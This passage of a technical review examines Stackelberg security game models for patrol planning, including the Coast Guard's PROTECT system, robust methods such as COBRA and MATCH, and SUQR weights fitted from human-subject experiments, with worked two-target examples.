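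The value 1.5 is therefore a compromise between possible attackers, not an estimate of how terrorists behave. It depends on the range chosen for λ and on weighting every value in that range equally, and no data supported either choice. The procedure also considered only plans that were optimal for a single λ. A plan designed for the whole mix of attackers might have done better, but PASAQ could handle only one type of attacker. Shieh and colleagues called selecting λ a complex issue and left it to future work.

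### What the Coast Guard gave up

Unlike the games in ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS, the Boston game was zero-sum. The designers chose this for simplicity, since separate attacker payoffs would have required more estimates from experts. The Coast Guard proposed to relax this assumption later.

The plan for a perfectly rational attacker was therefore also the maximin plan. An and colleagues mention this only in passing, but it affects how to interpret their comparison. Unlike the equilibrium plan in the original two-target game, the perfect-rationality plan in Boston did not depend on predicting the attacker's choice. It gave the defender the highest possible guaranteed expected payoff, provided that the payoffs were right and the boats kept to the planned coverage. Switching to quantal response could not raise that guarantee and might lower it, but the defender could expect to do better against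 attackers who make mistakes.

A zero-sum version of the two-target game, with the defender's payoffs unchanged, illustrates the trade-off. Maximin still guards A with probability 0.75, and the best plan for λ = 1.5 raises this to about 0.77. The table gives the defender's expected payoff against four attackers.

| Plan | x | Random attacker | λ = 1.5 | λ = 4 | Perfectly rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
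| Perfect rationality (also maximin) | 0.75 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1.5 | 0.77 | −0.92 | −0.96 | −1.01 | −1.08 |

The quantal response plan makes A the less attractive target. Attackers who choose A by mistake meet a guard more often, which more than makes up for the weaker protection at B as long as at least a quarter of attacks go to A. This holds up to a λ of about 3.4, and maximin is better against more careful attackers. Compared with maximin, the quantal response plan gains the defender 0.04 if the attacker is as error-prone as assumed, but it lowers the guaranteed payoff by 0.08.

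### The simulations

An and colleagues compared the plans on the Boston game by simulating attackers with λ from 0 to 6. They also tested a plan that spread patrols at random and a plan that assumed random attacks. Both did well against a random attacker, but their results fell steeply as λ rose.

The plan for λ = 1.5 did better than the perfect-rationality plan throughout the range of λ that the experts had accepted, from 0.5 to 4. As λ rises, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the target that is worst for the defender. The perfect-rationality plan has the best possible result against such an attacker, so it must overtake the other plan at some λ above 4.

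All the simulated attackers followed the logit formula, and the team had chosen a λ of 1.5 because it did well on average against such attackers. The simulation shows that a planner can misjudge λ considerably and still benefit from quantal response. It doesn't test whether terrorists choose targets as the formula describes.

The team also simulated patrols that departed from the plan, as happens when the Coast Guard calls a crew away to other work. Each target's actual coverage could differ from its planned coverage by up to 0.1, or by up to 0.2 in a harsher test. Both plans did worse, but the quantal response plan now did better than the other at every λ tested from 0 to 6, and its advantage grew with the size of the errors.

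Random variation in coverage weakens the perfect-rationality plan more because that plan raises the defender's worst result until many targets share it. At least one of these targets will probably get less protection than planned, and a careful attacker will choose it. The quantal response plan usually has only one target with the worst result, and an error there is as likely to help the defender as to hurt.

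Suppose five targets share the minimum, and guarding any one of them is worth ten points to the defender. If the coverage of each target shifts independently up or down by as much as 0.1, the worst-hit target loses 0.067 of its coverage on average, and the defender loses 0.67 points against an attacker who finds it. With shifts of up to 0.2, the defender loses 1.33 points. If only one target is at the minimum and the rest are well above it, the average loss is zero.

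The simulated errors raised coverage as often as they lowered it, but a crew that leaves a patrol early can only lower it. The crew also misses all the remaining areas on its route, so the errors at those targets are linked. When targets lose coverage together, one is less likely to end up with far less coverage than the others, so the advantage of quantal response could be smaller in practice than in the simulation.

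Shieh and colleagues report two further tests, which also favoured the quantal response plan. In one, the attacker misjudged each target's coverage by up to 0.1 or 0.2, which improved the quantal response plan's result. To see why, suppose the defender would lose 2 from an attack on one target and 1 from an attack on another. A careful attacker already prefers the more damaging target. Underestimating its coverage doesn't change that choice, but overestimating it may send the attacker to the other target. Under the perfect-rationality plan, many targets are equally bad for the defender, so switching between them makes little difference.

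In the other test, the researchers added random errors to the attacker's payoffs. Both plans did better than before because the attacker no longer wanted exactly what would hurt the defender most.

### Patrols before and after

An and colleagues compared real patrols before and after PROTECT was introduced, which earlier reports on deployed security games had not done. They counted how often boats visited each patrol area on each day of the week, over a number of weeks, but withheld the actual counts for security reasons.

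Before PROTECT, patrols were scarce on the second day of the week and peaked on the fifth. The ranking of areas by number of visits also changed from day to day, even though the value of the targets stayed the same. With PROTECT, the lull on the second day disappeared, and the more valuable areas consistently received more visits. The base area had the most visits because every patrol starts and ends there.

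Defense Media Network reports that Station Boston made more visits than the Coast Guard required, without extra crews or boat hours, and returned more often to the sites that the service's risk model ranked highest. Planning 60 days of patrols in advance also made it easier to schedule rest, training and boat maintenance.

These figures are good evidence that PROTECT made patrols less predictable and matched them more closely to the value of the targets. However, they don't show that quantal response was the right attacker model. DOBSS also produces random schedules that account for the targets' value, and would presumably have removed the weekly pattern too. To compare the attacker models, the Coast Guard would have needed to run patrols based on each and observe how attackers responded.

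The comparison is also an imperfect test of the software, because at the same time the Coast Guard replaced its patrol areas with fewer, larger ones and reconsidered what crews should do in each.

### The mock attackers

The Coast Guard also formed an "adversarial perspective team" to assess the port from the viewpoint of terrorists with ties to al-Qaeda or its affiliates. The team considered such attackers' intentions, skills, resources and culture, and judged how strongly the patrols would deter them before and after PROTECT was introduced. It found that deterrence had improved, but An and colleagues do not report by how much.

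Such a team can notice weaknesses that a payoff table leaves out, such as a crew that passes a target without looking at it. But its members were estimating how terrorists would react, much as the experts had when they set the range for λ. The team was also not independent of the project. Its advice had contributed to the adoption of quantal response, and it had taught the boat crews to patrol better. An and colleagues, who include Coast Guard officers, attribute the improved patrols to both this guidance and PROTECT, so the assessment can't isolate the effect of the schedules.

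The other signs of success have the same problem. Crews filed no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT and some afterwards. Businesses in the port remarked that the Coast Guard seemed "to be everywhere, all the time". Either less predictable patrols or more attentive crews could explain both. Rear Admiral Daniel Neptun, who commanded the Coast Guard district, told Defense Media Network that the project had invigorated the crews and become a source of pride for them.

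The port was not attacked before or after the change, so the Coast Guard could not measure whether PROTECT prevented any attacks. A port whose patrols deter every attacker has the same record as a port that nobody planned to attack. The researchers also had no data on real attackers' choices of target with which to estimate λ or check the logit formula. The evaluation could establish that the Coast Guard was able to use the system and that its patrols had improved by the service's own standards, but the attacker model still rested on laboratory games and expert judgment.

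### Other ports and present status

The Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success and extended PROTECT to New York, a larger and more complicated port, in early 2012, then to Los Angeles and Long Beach on February 1, 2013. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013) reported that the service was still vetting the software for possible national use and put the number of US ports at 361. In April 2013 the team received the 2012 Daniel H. Wagner Prize for operations research practice. *ARMOR-PROTECT Project Wins Wagner Prize*, published by CREATE, the research centre that had supported the work, reported that the Coast Guard was working to deploy the system across the country.

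Sinha (2015), in *Physical security to cybersecurity*, adds Houston to the list and describes a separate application that the Coast Guard had used since April 2013 to assign escort boats to ferries. In June 2016 Route Fifty reported that PROTECT was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston and that wider deployment was under consideration.

It is unclear whether the Coast Guard still uses the system. An undated page on the U.S. Coast Guard website says that Station Boston "continues using PROTECT" and that a service-wide release will follow tests in New York and Los Angeles. But an archived copy of the site contained the same text in August 2012.

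## Planning for deviations without predicting them

The Coast Guard had to choose a value of λ without any attack data to estimate it from. Robust planning avoids this problem by choosing an allocation that limits the defender's loss if attackers make a mistake, without predicting how often they will make each one. Maximin is the most cautious version, because it prepares for an attack on any target, regardless of the attacker's preferences. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers at the University of Southern California and their colleagues published three methods that use those preferences without relying on them completely.

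### COBRA and the near-best targets

COBRA (Combined Observability and Bounded Rationality Assumption) prepares the defender for an attack on any target whose expected value to the attacker is within a margin ε of the best. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) find the coverage that gives the defender the best result when the attacker picks whichever near-best target hurts the defender most, without assigning probabilities to these targets. Real attackers may not be trying to hurt the defender as much as possible, but the defender will do at least as well if they choose any other near-best target.

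In the two-target game, B is worth 20x − 8 more than A to the attacker. Suppose ε is 2. While x is between 0.30 and 0.50, both targets are near-best, and the defender has to prepare for an attack on A, which would give a result below −4. At x = 0.50, B's lead reaches 2 and A is no longer near-best, so the defender expects an attack on B and a result of 0. Raising x further would only weaken the protection of B, so COBRA chooses x = 0.50.

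With ε = 0, the method gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, including its favourable tie-breaking rule. In the two-target game, the defender can expect 0.20 less for each extra point of ε until ε = 7, where the plan reaches x = 0.75 and is the same as maximin. Pita and colleagues proved that the plan is the same as maximin in every game once ε is more than twice the attacker's largest payoff in absolute value. In a zero-sum game ε makes no difference, because an attacker who settles for a worse target gives the defender a better result.

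The program extends DOBSS. One set of binary variables still marks the attacker's best target, and a second set marks every target whose payoff to the attacker is within ε of the best. The program maximizes a value that can't exceed the defender's expected payoff at any marked target, which maximizes the defender's worst case among those targets.

### Attackers who haven't seen enough

COBRA also allows for attackers who haven't watched the patrols long enough to learn the coverage. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them all as equally likely, and that they are slow to move away from this starting point as evidence comes in. This is called an anchoring bias. In COBRA, the attacker believes that the probability of each possible deployment of the guards is

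α × (1 / number of deployments) + (1 − α) × (true probability),

where α is 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing and 0 for one who knows the true probabilities.

The two-target game has two deployments, with the guard at A or at B. If x is 0.30, an attacker with α = 0.5 believes it is 0.40 and sees a tie. A defender who expects this attacker and ignores ε can lower x from 0.40 to 0.30, which raises the result of an attack on B from 0.40 to 0.80. But if the attacker has learned the true coverage, A is clearly the better target, and the defender gets −6.40. With the margin ε, the defender gives up some of the expected result in exchange for protection. A defender who sets α above 0 aims for a higher expected result but risks a larger loss if the prediction about the attacker is wrong.

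### COBRA against human players

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA with 218 people, who played 2,960 games in which they chose one of eight doors guarded by three pirates. Before choosing, players saw either zero, five, or twenty past deployments, or the exact coverage. One of the four payoff tables was zero-sum. The researchers designed the other three so that small departures from the attacker's best choice would hurt the defender, so a robust method should help most in those games.

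In the first table, the equilibrium plan was supposed to give the defender 0.39. When players saw the exact coverage, only 12.5 percent chose the door that the plan relied on, and the defender averaged −2.19, which is worse than the −1.63 that maximin guaranteed. A COBRA plan with ε = 2.5 and α = 0.37 was supposed to give −0.30 and averaged −0.33, because 95 percent of players chose a door that gave the defender at least the expected amount.

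COBRA did not always do best. In the third table, when players were shown the exact coverage, the equilibrium plan averaged −1.50, significantly better than all the others. A COBRA plan with α = 0.5 later averaged −1.35 against 40 new players, but the researchers had tried this value because their first choices had done badly.

The evidence for the anchoring bias is mixed. When players had seen no deployments, plans that assumed α = 1 did best in all four tables, as expected. Players who saw the exact coverage should have had no bias, yet an intermediate α beat α = 0 in three of the four tables. Pita and colleagues suggested that people find it hard to compare doors when the coverage is spread very evenly, and that a higher α helped by making the plan less even. If so, α was partly a second tuning parameter rather than a measure of what the attacker had seen.

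The researchers had no firm basis for choosing ε either. They used 2.5 because it put three or four doors in the near-best set and produced plans that differed from both the equilibrium and maximin plans. They left a more precise method of choosing ε to future work.

### The hard cutoff

A larger problem is that COBRA's protection stops abruptly at ε. At x = 0.50 in the two-target game, A is worth exactly 2 less than B to the attacker, so the planner disregards it. If the attacker chooses A anyway, the defender gets −4 instead of 0.

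In the 2013 experiments by Yang and colleagues, 35 percent of human players' choices fell outside COBRA's near-best set. COBRA guarded one of the gates outside this set no more than 5 percent of the time. RPT had also left that gate exposed, and about 10 percent of players attacked it.

Quantal response has no cutoff, but a badly fitted λ can also leave a target poorly guarded. In 2011, Pita and colleagues compared COBRA with BRQR, the first algorithm for planning against quantal response, using players who had seen only five deployments. With the anchoring bias added, BRQR averaged better than COBRA in three of four payoff tables, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In the fourth table, BRQR without anchoring used λ = 0.12, fitted to the players' earlier choices across all the tables. The resulting plan guarded gate 4 only 15 percent of the time, compared with 44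 percent under λ = 0.76. That made gate 4 the most valuable target for the attacker, and 9 of the 18 players chose it.

### MATCH

In 2012, Pita and colleagues introduced MATCH, which uses neither a cutoff nor a λ. If the attacker deviates from its best target, MATCH limits the defender's loss to β times the attacker's loss. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up three points can reduce the defender's payoff by no more than three.

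The planner maximizes a result γ that can't exceed the defender's expected payoff at the attacker's best target. For every other target j that isn't guarded with certainty, γ must also satisfy

γ − (defender's expected payoff at j) ≤ β × (attacker's value at the best target − attacker's value at j).

In the two-target game, an attacker who chooses A over B loses 20x − 8. The defender's result falls from 2 − 4x to 12x − 10, a loss of 12 − 16x. With β = 1, the second loss can't be larger than the first, which requires x to be at least 0.556. Guarding A more than this would weaken B for no reason, so the planner stops there. The same calculation for any β gives

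x = (3 + 2β) / (4 + 5β).

At β = 0, x is 0.75, as in maximin. No deviation may then reduce the defender's expected payoff, so γ can't exceed that payoff at any target. Maximizing γ therefore maximizes the defender's worst-case payoff. Pita and colleagues showed that MATCH with β = 0 gives the same worst-case bound as maximin in every security game.

As β grows, x falls towards 0.40, the equilibrium plan. A very large β allows the defender to lose a lot from even a small mistake by the attacker, so the rule hardly restricts the planner except at a tie. An attacker who chooses between tied targets loses nothing, so the rule allows the defender no loss either, however large β is. The planner therefore has to break the tie with a small shift in coverage. At β = 100, for example, x is 0.403.

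The next table completes the two-target game. The last column shows the defender's expected result if the attacker picks the target that is worst for the defender.

| Plan | x | Perfectly rational attacker | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.40 | 0.40 | −2.40 | −5.20 |
| COBRA, ε = 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.72 | −4 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.56 | −0.22 | −0.49 | −3.33 |
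| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.57 | −0.28 | −0.48 | −3.16 |
| Maximin | 0.75 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the initial move away from the tie. Raising x from 0.40 to 0.50 lowers the defender's payoff by 0.40 against a perfectly rational attacker but increases it by 1.68 against the noisy one. Raising x further to 0.56 adds only 0.23 against the noisy attacker. The MATCH plan does almost as well against the noisy attacker as the plan designed for that attacker, even though MATCH uses no estimate of λ.

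The extra coverage at A also protects against mistakes in the payoffs. With x = 0.41, a perfectly rational attacker switches to A if the true reward for an unguarded attack on B is 7 instead of 8. With MATCH's plan, the attacker still prefers B as long as the true reward is above 2.4.

The planner still has to choose β, and β = 0.1 would have put x at 0.71, close to maximin. Pita and colleagues regard β as a measure of how much the defender is willing to give up for protection. Unlike λ, it isn't an estimate of anyone's behaviour. But β relates the defender's payoff scale to the attacker's, so a planner who rescaled one side's payoffs would also need to change β.

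### The 2012 experiment

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR in the largest experiment on security games at the time, with 363 players, 8,823 games and 104 payoff tables. Earlier studies had used at most ten tables. Players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk again chose one of eight gates protected by three guards. They received $1.50, plus or minus 15 cents for each point they won or lost in a small sample of their games. Two of the games had an obviously best gate, and the researchers discarded the results of anyone who didn't choose it.

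Four of the tables came from the earlier work on BRQR. MATCH did significantly better in two of them, and there was no significant difference in the other two. The plans were similar, though, with coverage at any gate differing by at most 12.6 percentage points.

To find the other 100 tables, the researchers generated 1,000 in which the two sides' payoffs ranged from uncorrelated to strongly opposed. They then picked tables for which the MATCH and BRQR plans ranged from almost identical to very different. This covered much more of the range of possible games than the earlier experiments had. The researchers used β = 1 throughout without tuning it, and λ = 0.75, close to the original estimate of 0.76.

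They also tested whether the players' choices in each table could plausibly have come from the logit formula with that λ. The next table shows the results of this test alongside those of the contest, again at the 5 percent level.

| Fit of the logit formula | MATCH better | No significant difference | BRQR better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Not rejected | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| All 100 tables | 42 | 52 | 6 |

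MATCH won 42 tables and lost 6 against quantal response planning. Nearly all of its wins came where the logit formula fitted badly. In the 17 tables where the test did not reject the formula, the two methods did about equally well. Pita and colleagues took this as a sign that even a decent model of human choice may not beat robust planning. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that quantal response plans are competitive when the model is roughly right, and it was wrong in most of these games.

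The problem might have been the value of λ rather than the formula. To check, the researchers took 15 of the tables that MATCH had won and estimated a separate λ for each from the players' earlier choices. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which means almost random choice, to 1.39. Another 41 players then faced MATCH plans, still with β = 1, and BRQR plans based on the new estimates. MATCH won 8 of the 15 tables, and the other 7 showed no significant difference. The test rejected the logit formula in all 15, even with a λ fitted to each.

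BRQR had lost on all 15 tables before, so it did better with the new values. Part of that improvement may come from how the researchers chose the tables, because some of MATCH's original wins were probably due to luck, which tends not to repeat. The estimates of λ may also vary somewhat more than the true values, because each came from the choices of at most 42 people. Even so, the results give reason not to estimate λ in one setting and use it in another, which a planner without attack data has to do.

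It is unclear whether the Coast Guard deployed MATCH. Pita wrote in the abstract of *The Human Element* (2012) that the Coast Guard was evaluating one of his algorithms, but a footnote describes its deployed patrol system as using MATCH. Published accounts of PROTECT describe PASAQ instead. In later laboratory experiments, MATCH was outperformed by subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), a version of quantal response that learns how attackers weigh coverage, reward and penalty. Robust methods remained attractive for planning patrols in wildlife parks because, as Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe point out in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, behavioural models need a lot of data, which parks may not have.

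### Monotonic maximin

MATCH limits the defender's loss only in relation to the attacker's, so an attacker who makes a very large mistake can still do great harm. In *Monotonic Maximin* (2013), Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues raised this objection and proposed a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the mistake. Their planner assumes only that the attacker chooses a better target at least as often as a worse one, and equally good targets equally often. The plan maximizes the defender's result against the most harmful attacker who meets these conditions.

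Every regular quantal response meets this requirement, so the guarantee holds for the logit formula at any λ and for a population of attackers with different values of λ. The planner has no parameter to set. Jiang and colleagues also showed that adding the other requirements for a regular quantal response would not improve the guarantee.

In their example with three targets and one guard, monotonic maximin guarantees the defender −3.65 against any attacker who meets the condition, compared with −3.80 for the equilibrium plan and −4.38 for maximin. In the two-target game, it gives the same plan as maximin. An attacker who meets the condition may send up to half of all attacks to A even when B is much better, and x = 0.75 is the best plan for that case.

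The guarantee can depend heavily on how attackers treat ties. In the three-target example, the plan makes targets 2 and 3 equally attractive, so the condition requires attackers to choose them equally often. If they all attacked target 3, the defender would get −8.81. A small error in the payoffs could make target 3 strictly better, and the condition would then allow more attacks there than the planner prepared for. In simulations that added random errors to the attacker's payoffs, monotonic maximin did better than MATCH, maximin and the equilibrium plan when the errors were small, but lost its significant advantage as the errors grew.

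The method is also slow, because the program has to consider the orders in which the attacker might rank the targets. With ten targets, it took 446 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for MATCH. A more cautious version, which requires only that no target draws more attacks than the best one, handled 70 targets in under two seconds. Jiang and colleagues tested all of these plans only on simulated attackers.

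### What a wrongly broken tie costs

The 2012 experiment favoured robust planning over quantal response, but *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) supports using quantal response for much the same purpose. It treats a quantal response plan as insurance. The defender accepts a slightly worse result against a perfectly rational attacker in return for a better one if the attacker differs from the model in almost any way. On this view, the logit formula can be useful even if it describes the attacker inaccurately.

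In their game, the defender places a decoy machine, called a honeypot, at a randomly chosen point in a computer network, and the attacker picks a point to attack. Severity scores for eight real software flaws determine how valuable each point is. The larger of the two networks has 16 machines, including several that are copies of each other, such as a primary server and its backups.

Rahman and colleagues trace the weakness of the equilibrium plan to its ties. Ties are common in such plans because the defender guards the most tempting target until other targets become equally tempting. The planner then counts on the attacker choosing the tied target that is best for the defender, and enters that figure as the value of the plan. A quantal response attacker divides the attacks equally among the tied targets. As λ goes to infinity, the result the defender actually gets approaches the average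 over those targets. The plan therefore overstates its value by

(defender's best result among the tied targets) − (defender's average result over the tied targets).

In the two-target game, the planner enters 0.40, but the average of 0.40 and −5.20 is −2.40, so the overstatement is 2.80.

Rahman and colleagues note that breaking the tie with a tiny shift in coverage won't solve this, because a noisy attacker won't respond to it. The gap in value has to be on the order of 1/λ. For instance, making an attack on B a hundred times as likely as one on A requires a gap of 4.6/λ. That means raising x from 0.40 to only 0.42 if λ = 10, but to 0.70, most of the way to maximin, if λ = 0.76.

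To test how well quantal response plans protect the defender, Rahman and colleagues computed them for six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tried each plan against attackers with each of the six values. They did this for both networks and for two versions of the severity scores, which makes 144 comparisons with the equilibrium plan. The quantal response plan did better in all 144, including those where the defender had badly misjudged λ.

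The margins varied greatly with the payoffs. On the 16-machine network with the newer scores, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points, averaging 0.19, in a game where the defender's result was about −77. The equilibrium plan left five machines tied, and the defender's results at those machines differed by only 1.3 points. With the older scores, nine machines were tied and the differences were much larger. The plan's stated value was −63.1, but it yielded about −80.

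Some of these wins came against a weak baseline, because Rahman and colleagues tested the equilibrium plan with its ties intact. A sensible defender would at least have made the small shift. Leaving it out would matter most against careful attackers. In the two-target game, the defender's result against an attacker with λ = 50 is −2.40 under the equilibrium plan, x = 0.40, but 0.36 at x = 0.41. The comparison is more informative about noisier attackers, against whom a small shift barely changes the result.

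The study's headline gain of 46 to 175 percent comes from separate tests with 25 combinations of payoff settings. Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs separately for each combination and expressed the gain as a percentage of the equilibrium plan's result, so it depends on where the payoff scale puts zero. An improvement from −2 to −1 is a gain of 50 percent, but if every payoff were ten points higher, the same improvement would be from 8 to 9, or 12.5 percent. In the game with an average gain of 0.19 points, the gain is about a quarter of one percent. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute margins are modest and say their main finding is that the wins are consistent.

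A single quantal response plan, designed for λ = 2, was also tested against 18 simulated attackers, some of whom didn't follow the logit formula at all. It did better than the equilibrium plan against 12 of them, about equally well against two, and worse against four. The 12 included attackers whose errors were normally distributed and attackers who would accept any target within half a point of the best. When the latter always chose the acceptable target that was worst for the defender, the quantal response plan did better by up to 1.08 points.

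The four losses were small, between 0.12 and 0.24 points. Three were to attackers who picked at random 10, 25 or 50 percent of the time and otherwise chose the single best target. The fourth was to an attacker who assumed that the decoys were spread evenly and chose the best target on that basis. This attacker happened to pick the machine that the favourable tie-breaking rule predicts, so the equilibrium plan achieved its full stated value. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium plan is preferable only against a nearly flawless attacker, but an attacker who chooses at random half the time is far from flawless. All four attackers settle on one of the tied targets instead of dividing their attacks among them.

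The simulations had no human attackers and no MATCH plan, so they don't overturn the 2012 result. They do help answer whether a defender should plan for several values of λ at once, which PROTECT's designers couldn't settle because PASAQ could plan for only one value at a time. Rahman and colleagues compared a plan for an even mix of all six values with the plan for λ = 2 on the 16-machine network. The plan for the mix scored about 0.1 points higher against the most careful attackers and 0.03 points higher on average.

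## Learning what attackers weigh from human experiments

MATCH outperformed quantal response in 2012, but it remained unclear whether planners gain anything from modelling attackers. Quantal response applied the logit formula to expected values. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) kept the formula but replaced expected value with a subjective utility, in which attackers weigh a target's coverage, reward and penalty separately. The planner estimates the weights in this model, called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), from people's choices.

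### The formula

Let cᵢ be the coverage of target i, Rᵢ the attacker's reward if no guard is there, and Pᵢ the penalty if one is. The penalty is a negative number. The target's score is

Sᵢ = w₁cᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ,

and the attacker picks it with probability

exp(Sᵢ) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(Sₙ)].

SUQR has no separate λ, because doubling λ would have the same effect as doubling all three weights. Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015) point out in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* that SUQR is mathematically the same as the conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose between options.

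An expected value multiplies payoffs by probabilities that depend on coverage, so a reward counts for less at a heavily guarded target, and a penalty doesn't count at all at an unguarded one. SUQR instead adds weighted terms for coverage, reward and penalty, so ten extra percentage points of coverage lower the score by the same amount whether the stakes are large or small. Although this is an odd way to value a gamble, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on simple rules of thumb, and they cite older psychological research in which plain weighted sums predicted well.

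### The weights

The first estimates came from 33 people who had played ten games with eight gates and three guards. The players mostly avoided guards, with weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Raising a gate's coverage by ten percentage points lowers its score by 0.985, and its reward would have to rise by 2.7 points to make up for that.

Suppose one gate has a reward of 10, a penalty of −1 and 60 percent coverage, while another has a reward of 3, a penalty of −3 and 10 percent coverage. Their expected values to the attacker are 3.4 and 2.4. Quantal response with λ = 0.76 predicts that attackers will choose the first gate about twice as often as the second, whereas SUQR predicts that they will choose the second almost eight times as often as the first.

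The players gave the penalty about 40 percent as much weight as the reward. An expected-value calculation would give it 60 percent, since three guards for eight gates make the average coverage 0.375. Prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, would have suggested a figure above 60 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the weights by maximum likelihood. If Nᵢ of N players attack target i, the logarithm of the likelihood is

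w₁ΣNᵢcᵢ + w₂ΣNᵢRᵢ + w₃ΣNᵢPᵢ − N log Σexp(Sᵢ),

where each sum runs over the targets. With several games, the planner adds up one such expression for each. The first three terms are linear in the weights. The last term subtracts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a convex function, so the whole expression is concave. As with λ, a search can't stop at a lower peak.

The curvature also shows how precisely the weights can be estimated from the data. In any direction, it equals −N times the variance of the corresponding combination of coverage, reward and penalty, with each target weighted by its predicted share of attacks. The function is concave because a variance can't be negative. If the variance is zero in some direction, many sets of weights fit equally well. In the two-target game, for example, both penalties are −4, so w₃ can't be estimated from any number of observed attacks.

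With the weights from the eight-gate games, the defender's best plan in the two-target game is to guard A with probability 0.57, the same as under quantal response with λ = 0.76. The choice between the two models matters more in games with more varied payoffs.

### SUQR against MATCH

Nguyen and colleagues first tested SUQR's predictions on 100 payoff tables from the 2012 study. At the 5 percent significance level, SUQR was consistent with the players' choices in 51 percent of the tables, compared with 8 percent for quantal response with λ = 0.76. Pita and colleagues had found 17 percent for quantal response with almost the same λ, so the size of the gap depends on details of the test. A version of SUQR with two extra weights, for the defender's reward and penalty, was consistent with choices in only 44 percent of the tables.

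New experiments then tested plans based on the model, with 547 players and 11,102 games in total. The researchers generated 1,000 payoff tables and picked 22 for which the competing methods gave clearly different plans. At least 45 online workers played each of the eight-gate games, and the same people faced both plans. The table gives the number of significant differences in the defender's average result, including those from two later experiments with other players and larger games.

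| Players | Targets | Source of the weights | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 33 earlier players | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 | 33 earlier players | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers | 24 | 33 earlier players | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers | 24 | Refitted to 24-target games | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 13–1 result reversed the outcome of 2012, but much of the gain came from knowing more about the attacker, which can also help a robust method. Nguyen and colleagues improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's loss with the SUQR score instead of expected value. They also tuned β, which limits the defender's loss relative to the attacker's, by trying 100 values against a simulated SUQR attacker. The improved MATCH lost to SUQR planning in five tables and won in three, with no significant difference in the other 14. The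 researchers still preferred SUQR planning, partly because trying many values of β takes a long time in large games.

### Intelligence experts and larger games

The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. They played the same 22 tables against plans based on the online workers' weights. The plan for a perfectly rational attacker gave the defender a lower average payoff than the SUQR plan in all 22 tables, and the difference was significant in 19. So even people with professional security training didn't choose targets as a perfectly rational attacker would.

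Against the experts, SUQR's advantage over MATCH shrank to 6–3. Significant differences are harder to find with fewer players, but that explains only part of the drop. When every difference is counted, however small, SUQR planning had the higher average in 16 of the 22 tables against online workers and in only 11 against the experts.

The experts played somewhat better. Fitting the original quantal response formula to each group gave λ = 0.77 for the online workers and 0.91 for the experts. With two gates one point apart in value, an expert would choose the better one by odds of about 2.5 to one, compared with 2.2 to one for an online worker. The experts achieved a higher expected value in 34 of 44 games, but the difference was significant in only nine.

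Their SUQR weights differed too. The last column of the next table gives the extra reward needed to offset ten points of coverage.

| Players and game | Coverage | Reward | Penalty | Reward to offset ten points of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

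The experts paid more attention to the payoffs, and especially to the penalty, than the online workers did in the same games. Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test a plan based on the new weights.

They ran that test in a larger game, with 24 targets and nine guards. The old weights gave SUQR planning an 8–3 lead over MATCH, and weights refitted to 388 choices from the larger game raised it to 11–1. All three refitted weights were larger, which suggests that the players' choices were less random than the old weights implied. The experiment shows that refitting can improve SUQR planning, but also that the old weights were out of date once the number of targets tripled.

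### Differences between players

A single set of weights that describes a group of players may not describe any one of them. Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, compared nine attacker models on three existing sets of experiments, with more than 1,000 players and 25,000 games. All nine models used the logit formula but scored the targets differently. The comparison measured how closely each model fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

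Expected value fitted worst in all three experiments, and SUQR's three weights fitted better each time. However, the weights varied between experiments. The penalty had about half the reward's weight in the first experiment and almost four times the reward's weight in the third.

The experiments also differed in how much the defender's payoffs, which a perfectly rational attacker would ignore, mattered to players. Adding these payoffs to the model hardly improved the fit in the first experiment, in line with Nguyen and colleagues' result. In the other two, it improved the fit a great deal, and players gave the defender's payoffs about as much weight as their own.

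Cui and John then fitted each model to each player separately. Of the nine models, SUQR fit best for 28 of the 102 players in the first experiment, but for only 32 of 653 in the second and 34 of 294 in the third. In the last two experiments, a model with separate weights for both sides' payoffs was the best fit for more players than any other. Plain expected value fit best for 14 of the 1,049 players across all three experiments. These results are rough because most players made only 25 to 40 choices, but they give a planner reason to expect several kinds of attacker.

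### Repeated games and SHARP

Poachers return to the same park many times, so the defender can learn from their earlier choices, and they can learn from earlier patrols. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) studied this in *A Game of Thrones*, using an online game in which players placed a snare in a park of 25 cells protected by nine rangers. A coloured map showed the rangers' coverage. The reward rose with the number of animals in the chosen cell and fell with the distance to it.

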